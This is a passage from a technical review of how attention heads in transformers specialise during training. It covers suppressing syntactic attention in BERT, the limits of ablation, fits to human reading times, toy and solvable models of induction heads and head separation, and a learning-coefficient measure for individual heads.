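| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| SAS suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

Chen and colleagues say this training used about 13 million tokens, which must be a mistake. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens, so 100,000 steps come to about 13 billion.

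Suppressing SAS throughout training removed both onsets, or at least left neither clearly visible. The suppressed model's loss was 0.25 higher than the baseline's, which means the baseline typically gave the correct word about 1.3 times as much probability. BLiMP accuracy also fell, but at 0.67 it was still well above chance, so the model had learned much of what BLiMP tests despite having no visible syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues call SAS necessary for handling complex grammar, but the scores support this for only part of that ability.

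Longer training made the deficit more specific. By 300,000 steps, the suppressed model scored 0.73 on GLUE, close to the baseline's 0.74. On BLiMP it scored 0.62 against 0.75, with standard errors of 0.05 for both. It had evidently learned other ways to do most of the GLUE tasks, but not to make BLiMP's grammatical judgements.

Promoting SAS helped prediction early in training and harmed it later. By step 100,000, the additional syntactic attention had not improved the promoted model's grammar, as its BLiMP score matched the baseline's, and its GLUE score was far lower. Its high MLM loss should be interpreted with some caution, because training minimised the sum of that loss and a term rewarding attention to grammatical relatives, which trades somewhat worse predictions for more of that attention. The same caution applies to the model with SAS suppressed throughout, which was trained with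 a penalty on that attention. The model with brief suppression avoids this problem because it trained on the ordinary loss alone for the remaining 97,000 steps.

### A competing strategy

The suppressed model's loss had an early break at around step 6,000, long before the baseline's steep fall. For a while, the suppressed model predicted better than both the baseline and the promoted model. Chen and colleagues concluded that it was learning an alternative strategy that SAS normally crowds out.

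To find out what the strategy was, they took short segments from documents, hid one token in each and measured how much probability the model gave the hidden token. The suppressed model improved first on the longest segments and then on progressively shorter ones, which suggests that it began by using distant words. Its attention was also less tied to position, still concentrating on a few words but less often on the nearest ones. The model may have been drawing on the general topic of a passage, as a method that ignores word order would. The baseline improved on all segment lengths at about the same time, although its checkpoints were sparser at that stage and could have missed one length improving before another.

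If the two strategies compete, delaying SAS might help the other develop first. The researchers tested this by suppressing SAS for different lengths of time before removing the penalty. After a short suppression, SAS appeared sooner than in the baseline and the jump in UAS was larger. They suggest that the model had meanwhile learned word associations that made the syntactic heads easier to form.

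Longer suppression had the opposite effect. As the suppression period grew, the jump in UAS came later and became smaller, until there was no clear jump, even though the model was free to develop SAS after suppression ended. The model did not go through the syntactic transition after it had gone through the alternative one.

Models released from the penalty during the alternative transition, at around 6,000 steps, did worse on loss, GLUE and BLiMP than models released earlier or later. Their BLiMP scores dropped on nearly every type of grammatical problem, with ellipsis the exception. Models released well after the transition never recovered SAS but did less badly overall. The pattern held when the team tested every model exactly 50,000 steps after release, so differences in training time without the penalty do not fully explain it.

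Chen and colleagues infer that a model is fragile while it is reorganising, and that changing the training objective at such a moment can do lasting harm. The learning rate may also be a factor, because it was still rising over the first 10,000 steps, so all of this took place during the warm-up. A run with a shorter warm-up could show whether the timing of the fragile point depends on the transition or the learning rate.

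### Was there a critical period?

In animals, a critical period is the only stage of development in which some ability can form. Researchers have reported similar effects in neural networks, which may never fully recover from training on degraded data early on. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether SAS has a critical period. Their introduction suggests that the alternative transition ends such a period. Elsewhere they write that the behaviours they suppressed returned as soon as the model was allowed to learn them, so the term would not apply.

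Both statements describe observed results, but after different lengths of suppression. SAS returned quickly after 3,000 steps of suppression, but did not return in its usual form after suppression that outlasted the alternative transition. The second result looks like a critical period, but competition between strategies would also produce it. If a model already predicts well by other means, syntactic heads reduce its loss less, so the gradient towards them is weaker. Distinguishing the two explanations would require removing the alternative strategy and checking whether SAS then forms.

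The benefit of brief suppression is less robust than the harm from long suppression. At 100,000 steps the loss was 1.75 with brief suppression and 1.77 without it, a difference of about 2% in the probability given to the correct word. The team had tried several durations and chosen 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at that checkpoint, which tends to exaggerate an advantage. Brief suppression sped up learning, but by 300,000 steps both models had a loss of 1.55 and the differences in quality were no longer statistically significant.

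It may still have led to a different one. The probabilities that the two models gave to possible words differed more than those of two baseline runs with different random starting points, but their internal representations became about as similar as those of two baseline runs. So an intervention lasting 3,000 steps apparently still affected the model's predictions 300,000 steps into training, when the quality scores no longer showed any effect.

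### Why ablating a finished model is not enough

Ablation tests whether a finished model performs worse without a given component. Chen and colleagues argue that the result can wrongly suggest either that the model needed the component in order to learn or that it did not.

Ablation can make a component look essential when it is not. Suppose an early head writes a signal that was once useful, but a later head has learned to cancel it, so together they contribute nothing. If a researcher ablates the early head, the later one still subtracts the missing signal, and performance drops. The early head is vestigial: it has lost its function, but the rest of the network has adapted to its presence. Saphra compares such components to the human tailbone in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, and adds that interventions push a model into states it never met in training, where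 it may behave erratically regardless of what the component does.

The opposite error is also possible. A model may need a structure to acquire an ability but no longer need it later. Ablating it at the end of training would then have no effect, and a researcher might conclude that the structure never mattered.

Image classifiers can contain conspicuous structures that they do not need. Many have neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which such neurons were needed only briefly, early in training.

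It is unclear whether syntactic heads in language models are vestigial, and a recent test shows why we can't find out by studying only the finished model. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in the smallest GPT-2 model that attend from verbs to their subjects. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the subject and "made" fits the other noun. They scaled the model's preference between the two words so that 1 means it continues the sentence as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 means it continues as if the bed were. Then they forced all four heads to attend only to the other noun.

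The average preference fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. It was also unclear whether these heads mattered more than others. On the measure based on pairs of words, sets of four random heads had a larger effect than the syntactic heads in 12% of simulations, above the researchers' 5% threshold for ruling out chance. On a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words, random heads had a larger effect in 3.5% of simulations.

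Timkey and Linzen offer two explanations. Information about the subject may also reach the prediction by other routes, or the heads may have mattered earlier in training and are now vestiges. If they are vestiges, the same intervention should have a large effect at an early checkpoint and a small one later. Timkey and Linzen could not test this because GPT-2 has no public checkpoints, but they point out that others could use Pythia.

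### How well the BERT experiment isolates syntax

Intervening during training has its own weakness because it may change more than its target. Grammatically related words tend to be close together, so a penalty on attention between "ugly" and "nests" is partly a penalty on attention to neighbouring words, and the suppressed model did attend less to its neighbours. Its lower BLiMP score could come from a general difficulty in using nearby words rather than from the loss of syntax in particular.

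Chen and colleagues recognise that the penalty may affect related factors. They argue that it targets syntax as narrowly as they could manage, and that BLiMP scores improved after SAS rose even when they shifted the date of that rise. They accept that the cause may be a pattern closely associated with SAS and not SAS itself. They report no control that penalises attention between pairs of words that are equally close but not grammatically related. If BLiMP scores fell just as far under that penalty, the syntactic interpretation would lose most of its support.

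In the paper's own data, UAS had no significant correlation with either BLiMP accuracy or loss across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models. This is another difficulty for the claim that SAS produces grammatical ability, since if it did, one might expect models with higher UAS to do better on BLiMP.

The lack of correlation can be consistent with the suppression result. All 25 models had developed SAS, so comparing them tests whether having somewhat more or less of it matters, while the suppression experiment tests the effect of having almost none. If a model needs only a certain minimum of syntactic attention to handle grammar, variation above that minimum need not matter. The promoted model provides some evidence for such a threshold, because its BLiMP score jumped before its SAS had stopped rising. If the threshold exists, a researcher with only finished models would have found no correlation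 and dismissed SAS, even though preventing it during training impairs grammar. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and testing it would require models with several intermediate levels of SAS.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, later applied the same penalty to two-layer versions of GPT-2, which, unlike BERT, is a next-token model. With $\lambda = 0.001$, UAS rose briefly and then declined almost to zero, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ it hardly rose at all. BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger one. The link between suppressing SAS and poorer grammar therefore isn't peculiar to BERT. The worry about nearby words applies here too, since the penalty is the same.

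### Specialised heads and human reading times

Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in a different effect of specialisation. People take longer to read words that are hard to predict. Researchers measure a word's predictability by its surprisal, which is a language model's loss on that word. To judge how well a model's surprisals match human reading, they fit one regression that predicts reading times from simple features such as word length and frequency, and another that also includes surprisal:

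$$\Delta \text{LL} = \text{LL}_{\text{base+surprisal}} - \text{LL}_{\text{base}}$$

LL is the log-likelihood of the observed reading times under each regression, so a larger difference means that the model's surprisals explain more about human reading. In Pythia, this fit improves until about 2 billion tokens of training and then gets worse, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Aoyama and Wilcox proposed that the turning point depends on the formation of specialised heads, not on the specific figure of 2 billion tokens.

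Aoyama and Wilcox could separate the effect of head specialisation from that of token count because batch size changes how many tokens a model processes before its heads specialise. They trained small GPT-2 models with several batch sizes, added three Pythia models, and recorded when UAS and the induction score first passed a threshold. In some of the small models this happened at around 64 million tokens. On three collections of English reading times, the models fit the data best at about the point when the specialised heads appeared, although that point varied enormously from model to model. A fourth collection, MECO, did not show the pattern, and Aoyama and Wilcox mention known errors in its data. The fit did not decline in a model with no attention layers. It did decline in a one-layer model, which could not form induction heads in the usual way, so the decline does not require them.

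Next they looked for the heads responsible. Ablating a head that makes a model's surprisals less like human expectations should improve the fit to reading times. They tested this with 200 correlations across models, checkpoints, reading data and types of head. The results were inconsistent, with opposite tendencies in GPT-2 and Pythia, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. One of the correlations, 0.7, came from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model at 2 billion tokens, where ablating heads with higher induction scores tended to improve the fit to one set of reading times more.

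Finally, they intervened in training, again with two-layer GPT-2 models. They trained some with the syntactic penalty and others with a similar penalty on the attention pattern of induction heads. At the end of training, models with the syntactic penalty tended to fit reading times better than the unpenalised model. On one collection, their fit levelled off or kept improving after the point where the unpenalised model's fit began to fall. On another, their fit still fell, but by less. The induction penalty gave mixed results and made the fit worse on MECO at both strengths.

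Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the formation of specialised heads changes what the model learns afterwards, and that this later learning makes it less like a human reader. Their training experiment fits this idea better than the ablations fit the idea that particular heads cause the decline. But neither penalty removed the decline in every case, perhaps because specialisation continued in forms that the penalties did not cover. A simpler explanation could be that a penalty improves the fit just by making the model weaker, since beyond a certain point, weaker language models often match reading times better than stronger ones.

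*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers a rival account that doesn't involve heads, proposing that reading times mostly reflect short-range statistics, such as how often one word follows another. Readers usually look at a word for less than a quarter of a second, which gives them little time to take the whole preceding text into account. Pythia's surprisals matched reading times best at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, when its predictions were also closest to those based on counts of short word sequences. The two accounts could describe the same change, because heads that retrieve information from further back would draw a model's predictions away from short-range statistics. The correlations cannot show whether the heads cause the shift.

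Both accounts are hard to reconcile with results from Chinese. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Chinese counterpart of Pythia and compared 40 checkpoints of each model with three collections of eye movements. In the largest model, the fit to total reading time fell from its peak by 85% for encyclopedia-style passages and 24% for news reports, but by only 3% for a detective novel. Yet the model moved equally far from three-word statistics on the news and the novel. The model's training was the same for all three kinds of text, so neither the formation of its heads nor its move away from short-range statistics is enough by itself to make the fit decline.

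## Small models and theory: why heads divide the work and why it can happen suddenly

Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress syntactic attention in BERT, but it may have affected more than syntax. In a small network trained on an artificial task, researchers can intervene on one step of a computation at a time. If they simplify the network further, they can calculate the whole course of its training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses a small network to investigate why induction heads form abruptly.

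### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

Each training sequence has five tokens: an image, its label, a second image, its label, and a query image. With letters for images and digits for labels, a sequence might be A 0 B 1 A, and the correct answer is 0. The images are handwritten characters from 50 classes, which a separate, frozen image network turns into vectors. Each sequence assigns labels at random from five options, so the network can't learn a permanent label for A and has to look it up in the sequence.

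The network has two attention layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. Early in training its accuracy levelled off at about 50%, because it had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, rather than any of the five, but couldn't tell which one was right. Then the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. At the same time, heads in the second layer began attending to the correct label. The network also did well on classes of characters and pairs of labels absent from its training data.

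To solve the task by induction, the network needs three working parts. The first is a previous-token head in the first layer, which copies each image's identity into the position of its label. A second-layer head provides the other two, matching and copying. It finds the label whose position holds the image identity that matches the query, then passes that label to the output.

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to test how the parts interact. At every training step they replaced the output of one part with the correct result, so the rest of the network trained as if that part already worked. They did this in a version of the network with only one active head in the second layer.

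| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token only | The rest of the circuit | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token part | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
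| Previous-token part and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| Previous-token part and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

The loss fell smoothly only when a single part was left to learn. Singh and colleagues concluded that the abrupt change comes from the interaction of three parts that would each develop smoothly alone. They have direct evidence for matching and copying, but none of their clamps left only the previous-token part to learn. Supplying that part also made the task slightly easier, because the clamp kept each token separate from the copy of the token before it, whereas a normal network adds the two together.

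Clamping produced a different result from the usual method of measuring checkpoints. The researchers took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave each one perfect matching and measured the remaining loss, which depends on how well the network copies. By this measure, copying also appeared in a jump. In an ordinary run, copying improves slowly until matching starts to work, because copying the wrong label is of little use. A jump in a checkpoint measurement therefore doesn't show that the part is hard to learn or that it develops abruptly by nature.

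The three parts also explain why changes in the data delay the drop. With more classes of characters, matching took longer to learn but copying did not, and with more labels the reverse was true. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they did not test this.

### Why a product grows slowly and then fast

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a toy model in which success depends on the product of three learned vectors. Three single numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose the output is $abc$, the target is 1 and the loss is

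$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - abc)^2$$

With very small steps, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

and changes $b$ and $c$ in the same way. If all three start at 0.01, then $bc$ is 0.0001 and $a$ hardly moves. But as $b$ and $c$ grow, $a$ grows faster, and this in turn speeds up $b$ and $c$.

If the three numbers stay equal, each follows $dx/dt = x^2(1-x^3)$. They take 90 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.1, and the loss falls only from 0.500 to 0.499. Growing from 0.1 to 0.5 takes about 8 units and brings the loss to 0.38. Growing from 0.5 to 0.9 takes only 1.4 units and brings the loss down to 0.04. The three numbers grow the whole time, but most of the fall in loss comes in the last 1–2% of the run.

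Fixing some of the numbers at 1 has the same effect as clamping:

| Numbers left to learn | Rate of growth | Time from 0.01 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | $x^2(1-x^3)$ | 99.5 |
| Two | $x(1-x^2)$ | 5.3 |
| One | $1-x$ | 2.3 |

With one number left, the loss falls fastest at the start and there is no plateau. The length of the plateau also depends on the starting values. If three numbers start at 0.001 instead of 0.01, the plateau lasts about ten times as long.

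When all three numbers are zero, the model is at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Moving each number from 0 to a small value $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss by about $\varepsilon^3$, which is one millionth if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. With two numbers, the loss falls by about $\varepsilon^2$, or one ten-thousandth. The more parts a circuit needs before any of them is useful, the flatter the loss is around the starting point.

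### Why several heads learn the same job

When Singh and colleagues trained the full network, all eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree, though one was much stronger than the others. The finished network was about 98% accurate either with only this head active or with only the other seven active. Removing any of the weaker heads had almost no effect, even though some did well as the only active head.

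The network didn't need all these heads to learn the task. When it was trained again with just one active head in the second layer, a different one each time, it always reached near-perfect accuracy, but later than the full network did. Extra heads therefore speed up learning even if one would eventually be enough. A likely reason for the redundancy is that all the heads receive gradients while the loss is still high, and the loss doesn't penalise two heads for learning the same thing.

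It is less clear what determines the order in which the heads form. The head that learned fastest by itself was also the first to form in the full network, but the others did not form in order of how fast they learned alone. Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. If so, the later heads should do especially well on the 1,553 sequences, out of 78,400, that the strongest head got wrong. In general they did worse on these than on the rest, probably because the sequences were harder. There was some evidence for the idea in copying, where two of the later heads almost never failed on two labels that the strongest head often miscopied. The paper left the question open.

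The first layer was also redundant. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and most of the stronger induction heads could work with more than one of them. These results come from a small artificial task, though language models also have more than one induction head.

### A transformer reduced to 19 numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses a similar task, with $N$ pairs of items and labels followed by a query item. The network has two attention layers with one head each, and a final output layer. Several simplifications make it possible to calculate how training proceeds. All weights start at zero. Each step uses the average gradient over all possible sequences rather than a sample of them. Each layer's output is placed next to its input instead of being added to it, which stops the two from interfering. The items, labels and position markers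 are random vectors with no preferred direction.

Most of the simplification comes from the last assumption. Rotating all the items in the same way doesn't change the distribution of the data, so it can't change the average gradient either. This restricts each block of the weights to a multiple of the identity matrix or, for the position markers, a combination of the identity and one other fixed matrix. For vectors of length $D$, the network has $28D^2$ weights, or 280,000 if $D$ is 100, but 19 numbers describe all of them throughout training.

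Only three of the 19 become large. They set how strongly the model attends to the previous item, matches and copies, so they correspond closely to the three parts Singh and colleagues identified. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

For this three-number version they proved that copying always develops first, then matching, then attention to the previous item. The proof also assumes that all the vectors are at right angles to one another and that the query always refers to the last pair.

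The order follows from what untrained attention does. A head with zero weights spreads its attention evenly, so it returns the average of everything it can read. This average contains a little of the correct label, so copying it to the output is better than predicting nothing. Copying therefore has a gradient from the first step, whereas in the $abc$ model three numbers that started at exactly zero would never move. Once copying works, matching becomes useful. The first layer is still averaging, but each item makes up a larger share of the average at its own label than at later labels, because later positions average over more tokens. The second layer can use this weak signal to match items. Once matching and copying both work, the gradient towards attending to the previous item is strong, and that attention develops quickly.

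Longer sequences dilute the averages, which slows learning. The time until copying develops grows in proportion to the number of pairs, $N$, and the time until the whole induction head forms grows in proportion to $N^2$. Training runs of the simplified network agreed with this.

The quadratic rule doesn't carry over directly to language models. In the equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to real training runs, doubling the sequence length means induction heads start to form after about 35% fewer steps. One possible reason for the difference is that the toy network makes one prediction per sequence, while a language model makes one at every position, so a longer sequence gives the language model more to learn from in each step. Another is that repeated words in ordinary text tend to be close together, which the paper suggests shortens the context that matters.

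### Heads separate in order of signal strength

Neither of these studies explains how heads in the same layer come to do different things. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) addresses this with a model in which the heads start with small random differences and the data contain several signals.

A sequence in their model has $L$ tokens, each a vector of length $D$. One token, in a random position, contains a signal, and the others are pure noise. The task is to return the token with the signal. The network is a single attention layer with $H$ heads, and it averages their outputs:

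$$f(X) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{softmax}(X k_h)^{\top} X$$

The rows of $X$ are the tokens, and $k_h$ is the one vector that head $h$ learns. A head attends most to tokens that point in the same direction as its vector.

In the simplest case, the signal is the sum of two parts. The first always points in the same direction, and the second points randomly in either a fixed direction or its opposite. During a short initial stage, all the heads align with the constant part and remain alike. They must then divide the work to handle the second part, because a head that detects one sign tends to miss tokens with the other. Some heads align with the positive direction and others with the negative one. In a simulation with $D = 10{,}000$, the heads began to align with the constant part at about time 1 and began to separate at about time 10.

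The delay before they separate also comes from a saddle point. While the heads are alike, their gradients in the second direction almost cancel, and only the small random differences between them can grow. Catteau and colleagues, who studied the same model, write the growth of such a difference $m$, in the case where the signal has no constant part, as

$$m(\tau) = m(0)\,e^{C\tau}, \qquad \tau_{\text{split}} = \frac{1}{C}\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{|m(0)|}$$

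Here $\tau$ is training time, $\varepsilon$ is the size at which the heads count as separated, and $C$ measures how steeply the loss curves downwards at the saddle. For example, if $m(0)$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the heads separate after 3.9 units of time when $C$ is 1 and after 7.8 when it is 0.5. Stronger signals give a larger $C$, so when there are several signals of different strengths, the heads separate in steps, from the strongest signal to the weakest.

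With ordinary softmax attention, each head learns a combination of all the signals rather than a single one, such as the first with a positive sign and the second with a negative one. Three signals have eight such combinations, and in a run with eight heads, each head learned a different one. Sagitova and colleagues also tried a formula in which the heads share a single normalisation, so that heads with a poor match contribute little to the output. With this formula, heads tended to learn single signals. When the signals were images of handwritten digits, heads with ordinary softmax again mixed several digits, while those with shared normalisation each learned a recognisable one. How neatly heads divide the work can therefore depend on how the attention layer combines them.

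If the heads separated unevenly by chance, a few later moved from the larger group to the smaller one until the split was even, which lowered the loss. So a head may not keep its first role, even in a model this simple and with no change in the data or the objective.

The analysis assumes a single attention layer, very long vectors and fresh data at every step. Part of it is proved, but the order of the later separations is based on heuristic arguments and numerical calculation. Sagitova and colleagues compare this order to how language models learn common word pairs before longer patterns and induction, but did not test their predictions on one.

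### The amount of data can also set the threshold

In an ordinary training run, a model sees more text as it takes more steps, so specialisation that appears late could be due to either the extra text or the extra steps. Catteau and colleagues separated the two by studying the same simplified network's best solution for a fixed dataset, regardless of how many steps it takes to find.

Whether the heads differ depends on $\alpha = N/D$, the number of training sequences divided by the length of the vectors. With one constant signal, one changing signal and enough regularisation, the heads in the best solution are identical below a critical value $\alpha_c$ and differ above it. The test error has a kink at $\alpha_c$, so in the limit of very long vectors the change is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. With several signals of different strengths, each has its own threshold, and weaker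 signals need more data because a small dataset doesn't contain enough evidence to tell them from accidents of the sample.

Time and data are closely related in this model. For the first separation, when regularisation is strong and the initial weights are small,

$$\frac{\tau_{\text{split}}}{\ln(\sqrt{D}/\eta)} = \frac{\alpha_c}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{C}$$

where $\eta$ is the scale of the initial weights and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation. The same curvature $C$ determines how long the heads take to separate and how much data they need. An abrupt change during training may therefore partly reflect how much text the model has seen. The derivation of the data thresholds uses a method from statistical physics that has no full proof for this kind of problem, though simulations matched its predictions.

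Catteau and colleagues looked for the same effect in BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads. They trained models on datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, with five random starting points for each dataset size. They hid the same words in each sequence on every pass. Each model trained for 10,000 steps, or about 43 passes through the largest dataset and 2,560 through the smallest. From each run they kept the checkpoint that predicted unseen text best.

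The syntactic attention score (UAS) rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the loss on unseen text also changed abruptly. Models trained on little data began to overfit early and never showed the jump in syntactic attention seen with more data. Repeating a small dataset many times evidently did not make up for its size.

This is the closest any of the solvable models comes to a test on natural language, and the results only partly match the theory. When Catteau and colleagues scored the four most common grammatical relations separately, all four appeared at about the same dataset size. The theory predicts separate thresholds for signals of different strengths, though the four relations may be similar in strength or may depend on one another. The researchers did find a sequence of thresholds in another experiment, on artificial text in which the next token depended on three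 groups of earlier positions. As the dataset grew, the trained networks used more of the groups, starting with the most informative.

Their overall UAS is also stricter than the one in the 2023 BERT study, because a single head has to find the parents for all relations. It can show that one head has become good at syntax, but not that different heads have specialised in different relations. The scores for separate relations are better evidence for that, because they can come from different heads. The critical dataset size depended somewhat on the learning rate, since the researchers stopped each run at its best point instead of letting it converge. An experiment on a finite model can also show only a steep rise, not a true kink.

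### Measuring how heads diverge in a language model

In the solvable models, researchers know the signals in advance and can measure how well each head aligns with them, but in a language model they don't know the signals. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a measure that can follow a head through training without assuming what the head does.

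The measure describes how precisely a head's weights have to be set. If many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, the head has a low coefficient. If most changes raise the loss, it has a high one. Researchers hold the rest of the model fixed and consider every setting of the head's weights, close to the current one, that changes the loss by less than $t$. If $\text{vol}(t)$ is the volume of this set, the coefficient is

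$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)}$$

(This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the regularisation strength above.) Suppose a head has a single weight $w$ and the loss rises by $w^2$ as $w$ moves away from zero. The allowed range is then from $-\sqrt{t}$ to $\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ shrinks this range by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss rises by $w^4$ instead, it is flatter near zero and the coefficient is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient. Roughly, the coefficient is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the best.

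Nobody can calculate this volume for a real model, so Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w) - \ell_n(w^*)\,\right]$$

Here $w^*$ is the current setting of the head's weights, $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with a low loss. The average is over random settings of $w$ near $w^*$. The coefficient is "refined" in that the sampling can vary the weights of just one head, and the loss can come from just one kind of text, such as computer code.

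The theory behind the estimate assumes the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training. The true values for transformers are also unknown. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values.

They applied the measure to a two-layer language model with eight heads per layer and no feed-forward layers, trained on part of the Pile. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types the researchers had assigned by examining what each head did: two previous-token heads, one head that attended to the current token, two induction heads and eleven multigram heads. A multigram is a common combination of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from". In the second layer, coefficients tended to be higher for heads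 that had memorised more multigrams and lower for heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or closing brackets.

At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient than the other on code. Ablation supported this difference, since removing that head most harmed the model's predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. That head also formed several thousand steps after the other. So heads with the same general role can specialise in different material and develop at different times.

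The language model also learned in a different order. Its previous-token heads developed before its induction heads, whereas in the 19-number network attention to the previous item came last. The most likely reason is that in ordinary text the previous token helps to predict the next one even without an induction head, while in the artificial task it helps only in combination with one. A part that is useful by itself can develop before the rest of the circuit, so the product model probably overestimates how long language models stay on the plateau.

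### How the measure led to a new circuit

Wang and colleagues then used the coefficient to look for heads whose role had changed. They measured it on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams. Partway through training, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall on this text. This was unexpected because ablation had shown that these heads were important for multigrams throughout training.

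To find out why, the researchers followed one of them, head 0:7. After 8,500 steps, removing it affected a varied set of multigrams, but by 50,000 steps its removal mainly affected closing brackets and quotation marks, which head 1:5 in the second layer also specialised in. They suspected that 0:7 and the other multigram heads in its layer had begun passing information to the second layer.

A patching experiment confirmed this for nested brackets. The researchers removed the contribution of the first-layer multigram heads from the input to 1:5 only. This began to raise the loss on nested brackets at about the stage of training when they had expected the roles to change. By the end of training, it had little effect on simple brackets, which 1:5 could handle without input from those heads. They call the combination of heads the multigram circuit.

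They also found that the weights of the two groups of heads became better aligned during the same period, as expected if one group had started reading from the other. In their own network, Singh and colleagues found this kind of weight-based score much noisier than interventions on activations, so the patching is stronger evidence. At the end of training, head 0:7 appears to support bracket matching, and only the earlier checkpoints show that it first did something else. A model with feed-forward layers might store simple multigrams in those layers instead, so larger models may not develop the same circuit.

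### A common starting point in every layer

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* starts from natural text and calculates what the first training steps do to the weights. For a model without feed-forward layers, small initial weights and $s$ steps of size $\eta$, it proves that the weights are approximately

$$W_O \approx s\eta\,\bar{B}, \qquad V \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar{\Phi}^{\top}\bar{B}^{\top}, \qquad W \approx \left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,\bar{Q}$$

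$W_O$ is the output matrix, $V$ is a layer's value matrix and $W$ is its combined query and key matrix. The matrices with bars are statistics of the training text. $\bar{B}$ records which tokens directly follow which, such as "truck" after "red". $\bar{\Phi}$ records which tokens appear earlier in the same text, such as "pond" before "fish". $\bar{Q}$ combines the two to measure how useful one token is for predicting what comes after another.

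The powers of $\eta$ show that the parts of the model learn at very different speeds. With a step size of 0.005, the multipliers after five steps are 0.025 for the output matrix, 0.00025 for the value matrices and about 0.00000002 for attention. Attention is slowest because its gradient passes through the value and output matrices, which are still small. As in the $abc$ model, each part receives little gradient while the parts it depends on are undeveloped.

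The formulas for $V$ and $W$ are the same in every layer, so all layers should learn the same word associations early in training, and specialisation should appear as a departure from this shared pattern. In a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories, the formulas matched the weights for much longer than the five or so steps that the proof covers at that model's settings. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 over 100 passes through the text (1 would be a perfect match). With a learning rate ten times as high, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

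Pythia-1.4B has feed-forward layers and 16 heads in each attention layer, so the formulas don't strictly apply to it. The researchers compared the associations between tokens in each layer with those the theory predicts from a sample of web text. Early in training, the two agreed strongly in every layer except the first, where attention did not match. Later the layers diverged from the prediction, beginning with the earlier ones. This supports the idea of a common starting point in a real language model, at least for associations between single tokens.

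Applying the same comparison to individual heads showed that heads diverged faster in layer 13 than in layers 2 and 24. Layer 2 was also slower to develop the predicted pattern. The theory did not predict either result. It treats each layer as having a single attention matrix, so it cannot describe differences between heads. The researchers examined individual heads in only three of the 24 layers, which is too few to establish that specialisation generally begins in the middle of a model.

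## Small models trained for longer: a learned strategy can be replaced

Head 0:7 in Wang and colleagues' two-layer model changed its role during training. With enough training, a small network can also replace a whole strategy. Singh and colleagues' 2024 network had to keep looking up the labels in each sequence, because they were assigned at random every time. If each character keeps the same label throughout training, the network can also memorise the labels, and it may eventually stop looking them up.

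### Two ways to answer the same question

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task of this kind. Each sequence contains eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a query image. Three of the eight images show the query character, usually in a different drawing.

A network can label a character by finding the matching character in the sequence and copying its label (in-context learning), or by recalling the label from its weights (in-weights learning). Both strategies give the right answer on every training sequence, so training accuracy can't show which one the network uses.

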